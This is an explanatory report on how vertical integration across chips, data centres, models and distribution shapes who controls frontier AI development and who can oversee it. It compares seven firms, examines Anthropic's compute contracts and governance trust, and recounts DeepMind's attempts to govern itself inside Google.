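# How vertical integration shapes control over frontier AI development and its oversight

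## What is a vertically integrated AI firm?

A vertically integrated firm owns several successive stages of making and selling a product. In artificial intelligence, those stages are designing specialised chips, running data centres, training models, and providing the apps and services through which people use the models. The standard example is Google, which designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, are much less integrated. They own their models and apps but rent most of their computing power from other companies, some of which compete with them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX fall in between.

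These seven companies do or supply much of the work on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Ownership among them affects who decides what to build and release, and whether outsiders can see what is happening and intervene. The firms treat integration as a selling point. Google's parent company, Alphabet, likes the phrase "full stack", and the columnist Tom Braithwaite reports that the word "vertically" appears 59 times in SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus.

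### The four layers

TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* divides the industry into hardware, computing clusters, models and applications.

The hardware layer consists of accelerators, chips that perform the enormous number of simple multiplications an AI model needs. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, and Google makes its own, called TPUs. A firm at this layer normally designs the chip and pays another firm to manufacture it, so even a "full stack" firm depends on outside suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places chip designers such as Nvidia far "upstream", meaning near the start of the supply chain, together with the manufacturer TSMC and with ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Google began developing TPUs more than a decade ago with Broadcom, which helped with the design and coordinated production,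 according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*.

One accelerator is far too slow to train a frontier model, so a data centre links many thousands of them and supplies electricity and cooling. A cloud company rents such capacity to others. Because chips differ in speed, analysts need a common unit. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, so a firm that leaves its chips idle scores as high as one that runs the same chips day and night.

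The third layer is the model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the function, compares each output with the one the developer wanted, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an immense number of times, and later rounds reward helpful answers or finished tasks. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough accelerators can run the model. Running it to answer a request is called inference. Compute is the computing power used for training and inference; Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* includes chips, data centres and power in the term.

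Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of that. About two thirds or more went into training, research and internal deployment, which is the company's use of its own models within its business.

Products and distribution form the top layer. A developer can offer a chatbot, sell access to a model through an interface that other companies' software calls, or place the model inside something people already use. Google took the last approach in November 2026 by adding its new Hydrogen model to Search and the Gemini app free of charge, as ynet's *גוגל מורידה את הכפפות* reports. A product is different from distribution, which is an established channel for reaching customers. Anthropic has a popular product, yet 48% of its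 revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, up from 11% in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

A firm that owns adjacent layers can tailor one to the other. *Google developing 'frozen' chip that embeds Gemini models for efficiency gains* (Hess, 2026) describes what would be an extreme case, a chip Google is reportedly working on that contains information from a Gemini model. Anthropic has taken the opposite approach, spending years building software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

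### Ties that resemble integration

Cen and colleagues classify links between AI organisations by whether one firm supplies, finances or owns another. Only ownership makes two layers part of one firm, though the other ties can be close enough to be mistaken for ownership.

Vertical integration differs from horizontal concentration, in which a few firms hold most of a single layer, whatever they own above or below it. A chip designer could dominate its market without owning a model, and if ten small companies each owned a complete chain from chip to app, the industry would be fully integrated but hardly concentrated. Size can also be confused with integration. Braithwaite lists cheaper capital and better access to electricity among the benefits that firms claim for integration, but a big company would have those even if it owned only one layer.

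Minority investment gives a firm part of another's profits and sometimes a say in its affairs. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a cap of 12%. The investment carries few votes, since Anthropic's listing prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), provides for a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by thezvi, counts Google and Amazon among these holders. An investor without votes can still have leverage. Google, for example, can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo.

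Companies can also tie themselves together through long contracts. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped the ties among 25 companies and found that strategic partnerships are the main link between labs and cloud companies, a pattern he calls "quasi-vertical integration". The term fits Amazon and Anthropic well. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller, customer and competitor, but it remains a separate company with its own managers and its own reasons to end the arrangement.

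### Degrees of control over a layer

Between owning a data centre and having no access to one lie several intermediate positions, and Anthropic's contracts happen to illustrate most of them.

A firm that owns its computing hardware decides how to use it and can later change that use. SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and with it the Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had reportedly used less than half of its capacity during 2025. The company now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own Grok models, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Ownership can also be shared, since outside investors or builders may hold part of a site, as Epoch AI notes of some of xAI's data centres.

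Under an exclusive lease, the tenant has sole use of particular equipment for a fixed term, and the landlord still owns it. Anthropic has five-year leases on TPU equipment from Broadcom, for about $161.2 billion in rent, and it plans dedicated data centres that partners will run for it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in half a year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

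A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. On these terms, Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion up to July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion up to April 2036. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can leave either deal only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to repair it. Such a customer is in much the same financial position as an owner, because idle machines cost it money too, but the supplier runs the building. Forlini reports from the prospectus that the supplier may also learn about the customer's computing needs and put its own needs first.

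Renting on demand is the loosest arrangement. The customer pays for what it uses and can leave at any time, but the supplier may not have capacity to spare. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its reserved capacity, usually at a higher price per unit.

A large contract does not always bind the parties tightly. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion, more than its minimum commitment to Google, but Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. These terms also expose SpaceX, which got 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from one customer. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Most of Anthropic's planned spending is harder to cancel.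 IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says Reuters reviewed an earlier confidential prospectus that projected at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, and found that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

### Who owns what in late 2026

The table below compares the seven firms across the four layers. "Owned" means that the firm designs its own chip in the chip column, and that it trains its own model in the model column.

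| Firm | Accelerator design | Data centres and cloud | Model training | Products and distribution | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned (TPU, with Broadcom) | Owned; some rented from SpaceX | Owned (Gemini) | Owned (Search, Workspace, Android) | TechTalks; The Straits Times; IBTimes UK |
| Meta | Owned (MTIA); also buys chips | Owned; some rented from Google and CoreWeave | Owned (Muse) | Owned (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp) | Epoch AI; TechTalks |
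| Microsoft | Owned (Maia); also buys chips | Owned (Azure); some rented from smaller clouds | Owned (MAI), behind the frontier | Owned (Windows, Microsoft 365) | Epoch AI; TechTalks |
| Amazon | Owned (Trainium, Inferentia) | Owned (AWS) | Owned; frontier model in development | Owned (AWS, including its Bedrock model store) | TechTalks; Braithwaite; Hindustan Times |
| SpaceX with xAI | Absent; uses Nvidia chips, chip factory in preparation | Owned, some sites jointly | Owned (Grok) | Owned (Grok, Cursor) | Braithwaite; Epoch AI; TechTalks |
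| OpenAI | First own chip, with Broadcom, due by the end of 2026 | Rented (Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave) | Owned (GPT) | Owned (ChatGPT); also sold through clouds | Epoch AI; TechTalks |
| Anthropic | Absent | Rented and leased | Owned (Claude) | Owned app; about half of revenue through rivals' clouds | Tom's Hardware; Hindustan Times |

Some entries in the table are less certain than others. Microsoft announced its Maia chip and Meta its MTIA chip in 2023, but those announcements are weak evidence of how much either firm relies on its own chips today. The data centre entries for OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta are based on Epoch AI's account of early 2026, so they may omit later deals.

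No firm in the table is self-sufficient. Even Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for compute from October 2026 to June 2029, subject to delivery, and it sells TPUs to Meta and Anthropic. Firms' positions also change quickly. In 2024, Aguirre recorded Anthropic as absent from every layer except the lab itself. SpaceX entered the model business only this year, and TechTalks reports that in June it bought the maker of Cursor, a coding assistant, for $60 billion in shares. Firms do not always become more integrated. Braithwaite recalls that IBM, which dominated mainframes with an integrated design, built its personal computer around Intel's chips and Microsoft's software and soon lost the market to nimbler rivals.

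A vertically integrated AI firm develops frontier models and owns most of the compute or the distribution it uses for them. Google and Meta clearly qualify, and SpaceX qualifies because of its data centres. An independent lab obtains most of its compute from other firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are both independent by this definition, despite ChatGPT's popularity. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because they own the compute and distribution to support a frontier model, but their own models have so far trailed the leaders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has acknowledged that the company is developing a frontier model, so its classification may soon change.

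### Two meanings of control

Control over AI development, as distinct from control over chips and buildings, can mean two things. Decision control is the power to decide what a company trains, and when and to whom it releases the result. Oversight is the ability of someone else, such as a board, court or regulator, to inspect what the decision-makers do, make them correct it, or stop them.

Under Anthropic's share structure, the founders have much of the decision control on paper, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has oversight. The seven founders will hold, through their own company, a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust does not manage daily operations and that public investors will not have the final say on either the general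 votes or the board majority. The extent of the trust's oversight is open to dispute, since thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule it. This kind of founder control does not come from vertical integration, and Anthropic is among the least integrated firms in the table.

A firm that brings chips, data centres and training under one management gains decision control because it needs fewer outsiders to agree before it acts, but oversight of the firm may shrink. Aguirre suggests that integration could make rules on reporting key inputs harder to enforce because of a lack of public information; a company that supplies itself has no sale to disclose. But he also thinks integrated companies might be better placed to meet strict privacy and cybersecurity standards, which would give a regulator with the right to inspect them more to examine. Aguirre leaves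 open how these effects balance, and suggests studying how vertical integration affected regulation in other industries.

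## Does integration put frontier decisions in fewer hands?

Integration may affect how many firms can train a frontier model differently from how many people must agree to a particular training run. Ten firms could have the capacity to train one, for example, while a single person at each firm decides what to train. Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips mostly help establish the number of firms, while the number of people who must agree depends on contracts, boards and shareholder votes.

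### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any computing power they rent abroad.

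Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch works from indirect evidence. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have supplied, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' reports, capital spending and its own research on large data centres. The margin of error is wide. For example, Epoch estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, but it plans to revisit this rule because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026). The data also miss some chips, and if smaller owners hold any of these, the five companies' share is overstated.

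Epoch AI's newsletter puts the same five companies at "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both figures are a few points lower than the 71% and 63% above. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI revised its underlying estimates, since a real change in ownership would not have changed the 2024 figure. The exact share could easily be off by five points, but it rose by about the same amount in both versions.

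Owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The range is wide partly because it is unclear how long chips take to install. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

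Google's lead is much smaller on this measure. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, shares the other half with older products such as recommendation systems. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including Gemini use through Google Cloud, takes slightly under half of Google's total. That would be a little under 2 million operational H100-equivalents, too close to OpenAI's 1.7 million for Epoch to tell which had more. Meta owned about 10% of the world's compute, more than OpenAI rented, but its frontier lab probably had less available than OpenAI did.

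The ownership figures end in 2025, and spending has risen steeply since then. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch calculates that if the two labs started with a fifth of the world's compute and their supply grew a third faster than the world total, they would have two fifths after two and a half years. The use of compute may therefore be concentrating in two labs that own very little of it, which integration cannot explain.

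### Whose agreement does a training run need?

Suppose that Google, Meta and Anthropic each want to start a large training run on machines already in operation. Google's main obstacle is internal, because DeepMind needs Alphabet's management to give it chips that Cloud and the advertising business also want. Management can settle that dispute itself, although it presumably cannot take back machines promised to paying customers, including Anthropic. An outside company matters only for the capacity that Google rents.

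Meta shows how quickly a company that owns its computing power can redirect it. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch, in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made frontier AI a priority and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". He could reassign Meta's own chips without a cloud provider's agreement, but Meta signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave for extra capacity.

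Anthropic's managers can also choose what to train, but they need at least one other company to keep the machines running. That company has usually agreed to this years earlier in a capacity contract, and does not need to approve each run. The table lists who could withhold something a run needs, including people who would do so only in a serious dispute.

| Who must agree, or could block | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
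|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who assign the compute | Alphabet's management, choosing among DeepMind, Cloud and other products | Zuckerberg and his managers, choosing between frontier AI and recommendation systems | Anthropic's management |
| Operator of the machines | Google; SpaceX for rented capacity | Meta; Google, Oracle and CoreWeave for rented capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller providers |
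| Suppliers of additional chips | Broadcom, Nvidia and the chip manufacturers | Nvidia and other chip companies | The cloud companies; Broadcom for leased TPUs |
| Board | Elected by shareholders | Elected by shareholders | Four of seven directors chosen by the trust |
| Holders of a voting majority | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Zuckerberg alone | Any four of the seven founders, except on the trust's directors |

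Google can start a training run on existing machines without another company's agreement, and Meta usually can too, but Anthropic needs the agreement of at least one supplier. Integration therefore does remove a party from the decision. But because Anthropic's suppliers have mostly agreed in advance, the difference matters less when a run begins than when a lab wants more machines or has to renew a contract.

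### Votes held by founders and by the trust

Shareholders do not normally vote on training runs. They influence them indirectly, by electing directors who can dismiss the chief executive. In 2025 Google's founders, Page and Brin, together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg held about 60% of Meta's votes in the same way, so outside shareholders could not outvote him. He is also chief executive and chairs the board, so the directors who supervise him owe their seats to him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject.

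Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, gives its founders a similar majority. Their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. In a dispute over a dangerous training run, the trustees could replace a majority of the board against the founders' wishes, and nobody at Alphabet or Meta has an equivalent power.

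The trust may not be a strong check in practice. thezvi, who thinks founders and employees together could overrule it, calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The employees' votes come from a special class of shares and, by his account, depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on that committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of two directors from outside the founding group, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

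Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Staggered terms make a sudden takeover harder, but they also make directors slower to replace for any reason, including a bad decision about safety.

Voting control varies among integrated firms too. Microsoft and Amazon own most of the layers but have no shareholder with a majority of the votes. SpaceX, which owns its data centres, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it listed in June 2026. Zuckerberg controlled Meta long before it trained frontier models. How many people control a firm thus seems to depend mainly on how its founders arranged their shares. Integration makes that arrangement matter more, because a founder who controls an integrated firm also controls its data centres.

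### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy and resell its models, and compete with it. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that these overlapping roles could cause problems with capacity, information and sales.

A cloud company's most direct control over a tenant lab is through capacity. Anthropic warns that a cloud company with too few chips could favour its own AI products over a tenant's. Such shortages are realistic. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. A contract for reserved capacity gives a lab some protection, but it does not cover the additional machines the lab may need when a model sells better than expected or a research result calls for a larger run.

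According to Hindustan Times' report on the filing, the suppliers can also see Anthropic's computing needs, prices and commercial terms, which a company would normally keep secret from competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes an earlier confidential draft in which Anthropic said that what the cloud companies learn about its business could influence how they allocate compute, and acknowledged that conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute".

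The suppliers also gain influence over labs by selling their models. About half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' clouds, where they could promote their own models over Claude. Reuters calculates that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. A lab that lost some of this business would have less money for its next model, even if its computing contracts stayed the same.

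These are warnings about what could happen, and companies going public list many possible harms, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The suppliers also have a lot to lose. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together provided about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue and 25% of Microsoft Azure's in the second quarter of 2026. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*, which reports these estimates, gives 6% for Amazon's cloud. Amazon looks more dependent in the long run, since the two labs account for 45% to 50% of the future payments its cloud customers have contracted to make. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's share offering price. Cutting Anthropic off would damage either company's cloud business and its investment.

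That mutual dependence protects Anthropic better against a refusal to supply it than against slower delivery or higher prices. Having several suppliers helps more with those problems, because Anthropic can move some work from one cloud's chips to another's. Forlini reports that the company also hopes to rely less on competitors through Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres that partners will run for it. An independent lab can therefore escape some of its rivals' influence by changing suppliers, without owning data centres itself.

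### Does integration keep newcomers out?

The first argument that integration puts frontier decisions in fewer hands is that a newcomer has no established business, such as a search engine or online shop, to support it while it builds. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend well over $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle already spend more on such projects than their operations bring in, so even they need outside finance. But this barrier comes from the size of the required investment, and it would exist even if every cloud company were independent and none made models.

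Integration gives a lab preferential access to chips. A lab inside Google can use chips without paying a cloud provider's profit margin, and its parent company decides who gets them first in a shortage. Outsiders can get the remaining capacity, but they may have to wait or pay more. This could keep a new lab from growing even if investors were willing to fund it. The advantage is hard to measure because integrated firms do not publish the terms on which one division supplies another.

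Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, is less worried about the model market. At the Technology Policy Institute's Aspen Forum in August 2026, he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He declined to say how many labs would be enough, but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports.

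Frequent releases by four established firms are good evidence of rivalry but weak evidence that a fifth could join them. The remark about cost is also hard to reconcile with the spending figures, unless "competitive" means matching what the leaders achieved some time ago, which may well be getting cheaper while the frontier becomes more expensive. Ferguson's own concern is with the chips, energy and construction that independent labs have to buy from others. He fears that monopolies in these inputs could squeeze the AI developers who depend on them, or that a company could buy its way into a chokepoint.

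OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that a lab can do without owning its hardware, since both reached the frontier on rented machines. Anthropic trained early versions of Claude on Google's and Nvidia's chips, then agreed to use Amazon's. Its collaboration with Amazon's chip designers began before Amazon invested, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment*, and two people familiar with the matter said that the agreement to use the chips was separate from the investment. So at least one integrated supplier, Amazon, welcomed a rival as a customer, because it wanted to prove that its chips could compete with Nvidia's.

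A new lab would face a much higher bill than Anthropic did. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and about 23 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its share offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from the company's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic already had a leading model and billions in revenue to show investors. It also raised $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make or sell chips or sell computing power. Its success shows that an established lab can stay at the frontier without owning data centres, but not whether a new lab could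 start from nothing in 2026.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give companies a cheaper way to enter the field, because a company can adapt one without paying for the original training. In May 2026, Epoch described DeepSeek and similar models as "not too far behind in quality". If the lag is short, a firm that controls a frontier model has only a brief advantage. But downloading a model does not give a company the compute to train its successor, and the supply of these models depends on developers continuing to release weights. Meta, which had made its Llama models widely available, withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026.

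Maximilian Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the outcome is still open and depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Only the largest companies will stay at the frontier if models remain distinct and expensive, but many more firms can catch up if models become cheap and interchangeable. Chip and compute providers do well in all four of his scenarios, including those in which model developers lose their power. On his account, a firm that owns both compute and models therefore has protection against that loss that an independent lab lacks.

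Integration between models and apps raises a related problem, which *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically. In the paper, a developer licenses its model to a separate company, the deployer, which adapts it for users. A rival developer enters in a second period. The deployer earns θ and pays a fee w per unit of use, and in the first period it spends cQ²/(1 + η) to make an app of quality Q. The parameter c sets the general cost of adaptation, and η measures how open the developer has made its model. The deployer's most profitable quality is (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c).

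If the developer and deployer merge, the fee disappears and the merged firm keeps the full θ, so it invests more in the app. It also chooses full openness, because its own app can no longer switch to the rival. But it gives up the option of using the rival's model when that would be cheaper to adapt. The balance depends on k, which measures how much the deployer learns by using a particular model. The merged firm loses little when k is high, because switching would mean giving up valuable experience with the first model, but when k is low, the lost option can outweigh the gain from removing the fee.

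Xu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and maximum openness of 1.5. With no learning (k = 0), two separate firms produce an app of quality 3.1 in the first period. In the second, the deployer switches to the rival's model, which has a low fee and benefits from everything the first developer made public, and quality rises to 14.1. A merged firm produces quality of 6.3 in both periods, so users gain from the merger at first and then lose much more. A calculation from the paper's formulas shows that the merger benefits users overall only when k exceeds about 0.17. Xu and colleagues find the same general pattern for the firms' joint profit and for total welfare, with different thresholds.

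Their result has limited bearing on the frontier. They assume that both models are equally capable, that neither developer does research to improve its model, and, in the main version, that the rival is available whatever the merged firm does. The merger joins a model to an app and involves no chips or data centres, so the result doesn't show whether owning compute keeps new frontier labs out. It does suggest checking, one layer up from compute, whether an integrated firm still lets its products use other developers' models. Users fare better in a variant where the firm can use those models in part of its business than under a complete ban on them. Amazon and Google, which sell Claude through their clouds while developing rival models, are closer to that variant.

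## What became of DeepMind's attempts to govern itself inside Google?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. They sold the company to Google in January 2014 and spent years trying to limit what Google alone could do with their technology. They began with an ethics board and later sought a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Much of this account comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the companies have confirmed only parts of it.

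### The ethics board of 2014

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind to Google. The company had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep DeepMind a separate entity. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price at roughly $500 million, while Hodson gives $600 million. The Popular Science article also said the deal reportedly required Google to create an ethics board, but had no details on what the board would do.

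Hodson gives a fuller account of the board's powers. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of the Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. If this is right, Google could not take over the technology by itself. But the restriction covered only AGI, so Google could presumably use anything less advanced, and Hodson does not say who would decide whether a system counted as AGI.

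DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement. The Guardian repeatedly asked for information about the board and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened it and called it "an internal board" that discussed confidential matters. The board's existence is therefore well documented, but the claims about its legal powers come from Hodson's unnamed sources.

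### The health panel

DeepMind was more open about the oversight of its medical work. In February 2016 it set up DeepMind Health under Suleyman, who planned an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. The work required sensitive patient records, so Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

The panel's members disagreed about its worth. Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was more for show than for real oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it, saying that members owed DeepMind no confidentiality and could speak openly.

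In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and, five days later, said that DeepMind Health would become part of it. Hodson reports, based on freedom-of-information requests, that the partner hospitals had only three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. Each hospital could therefore refuse to transfer its contract, a power that the panel lacked, although its members could criticise the move.

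### The talks that ended in 2021

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's senior managers had been negotiating with Google for years over greater autonomy. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of her article. Among other ideas, the founders had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) adds that the options included a partial spin-out.

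DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. On a video call, Hassabis reportedly said that an ethics board consisting mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge's article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* uses a tweet by Olson to identify this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council. It also notes that Olson's report did not mention the 2014 ethics board, whose fate is therefore unclear. Google reportedly objected to nonprofit status because it had already put so much money into DeepMind.

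Olson's sources were also anonymous, but a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge on the record that the lab had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. This confirms that discussions took place, but not that DeepMind wanted to escape Google's control.

The table compares the arrangements. Its entries for the spin-out and the nonprofit structure rely partly on how such arrangements usually work.

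| Arrangement | Power it would move | Who would gain it | What Alphabet would keep | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board, 2014 | Control of AGI, once it existed | A panel that included the founders | Ownership, the budget and the use of lesser technology | Hassabis confirmed the board; unnamed sources described its powers |
| Health panel, 2016 | Scrutiny, without a veto | Outside experts | All decisions, subject to the hospitals' contracts | Public panel; its leader spoke on the record |
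| Partial spin-out | Part of the ownership, and perhaps seats on a board | DeepMind's managers or new investors | A stake of unknown size | Unnamed sources |
| Nonprofit-style structure | The final say over research, and probably the claim on profits | A board that does not answer to shareholders | Influence as a funder or customer | Unnamed sources; DeepMind confirmed only that it discussed structures |
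| Review council, 2021 | Review of DeepMind's research and its uses | Senior Google executives | Full control | Unnamed sources and Olson's tweet |

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had alarmed Google's management, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the merger as an attempt to speed up progress and avoid falling behind. Google DeepMind presented the combined unit as a way to use Google's computing infrastructure to produce research breakthroughs and new products.

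The merger also made independence harder to revive. Before it, DeepMind had its own staff and research programme, so lawyers could have defined what a separate DeepMind would own. Afterwards its researchers worked with Brain's on Gemini, so a spin-out would now separate Google from its main AI model. But the merger put Hassabis in charge of that model, which gave him more influence over Google's products than he had as head of a research lab.

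### Who decides on a Gemini release?

Hassabis gave up that position in August 2026 and became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly the unit's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity".

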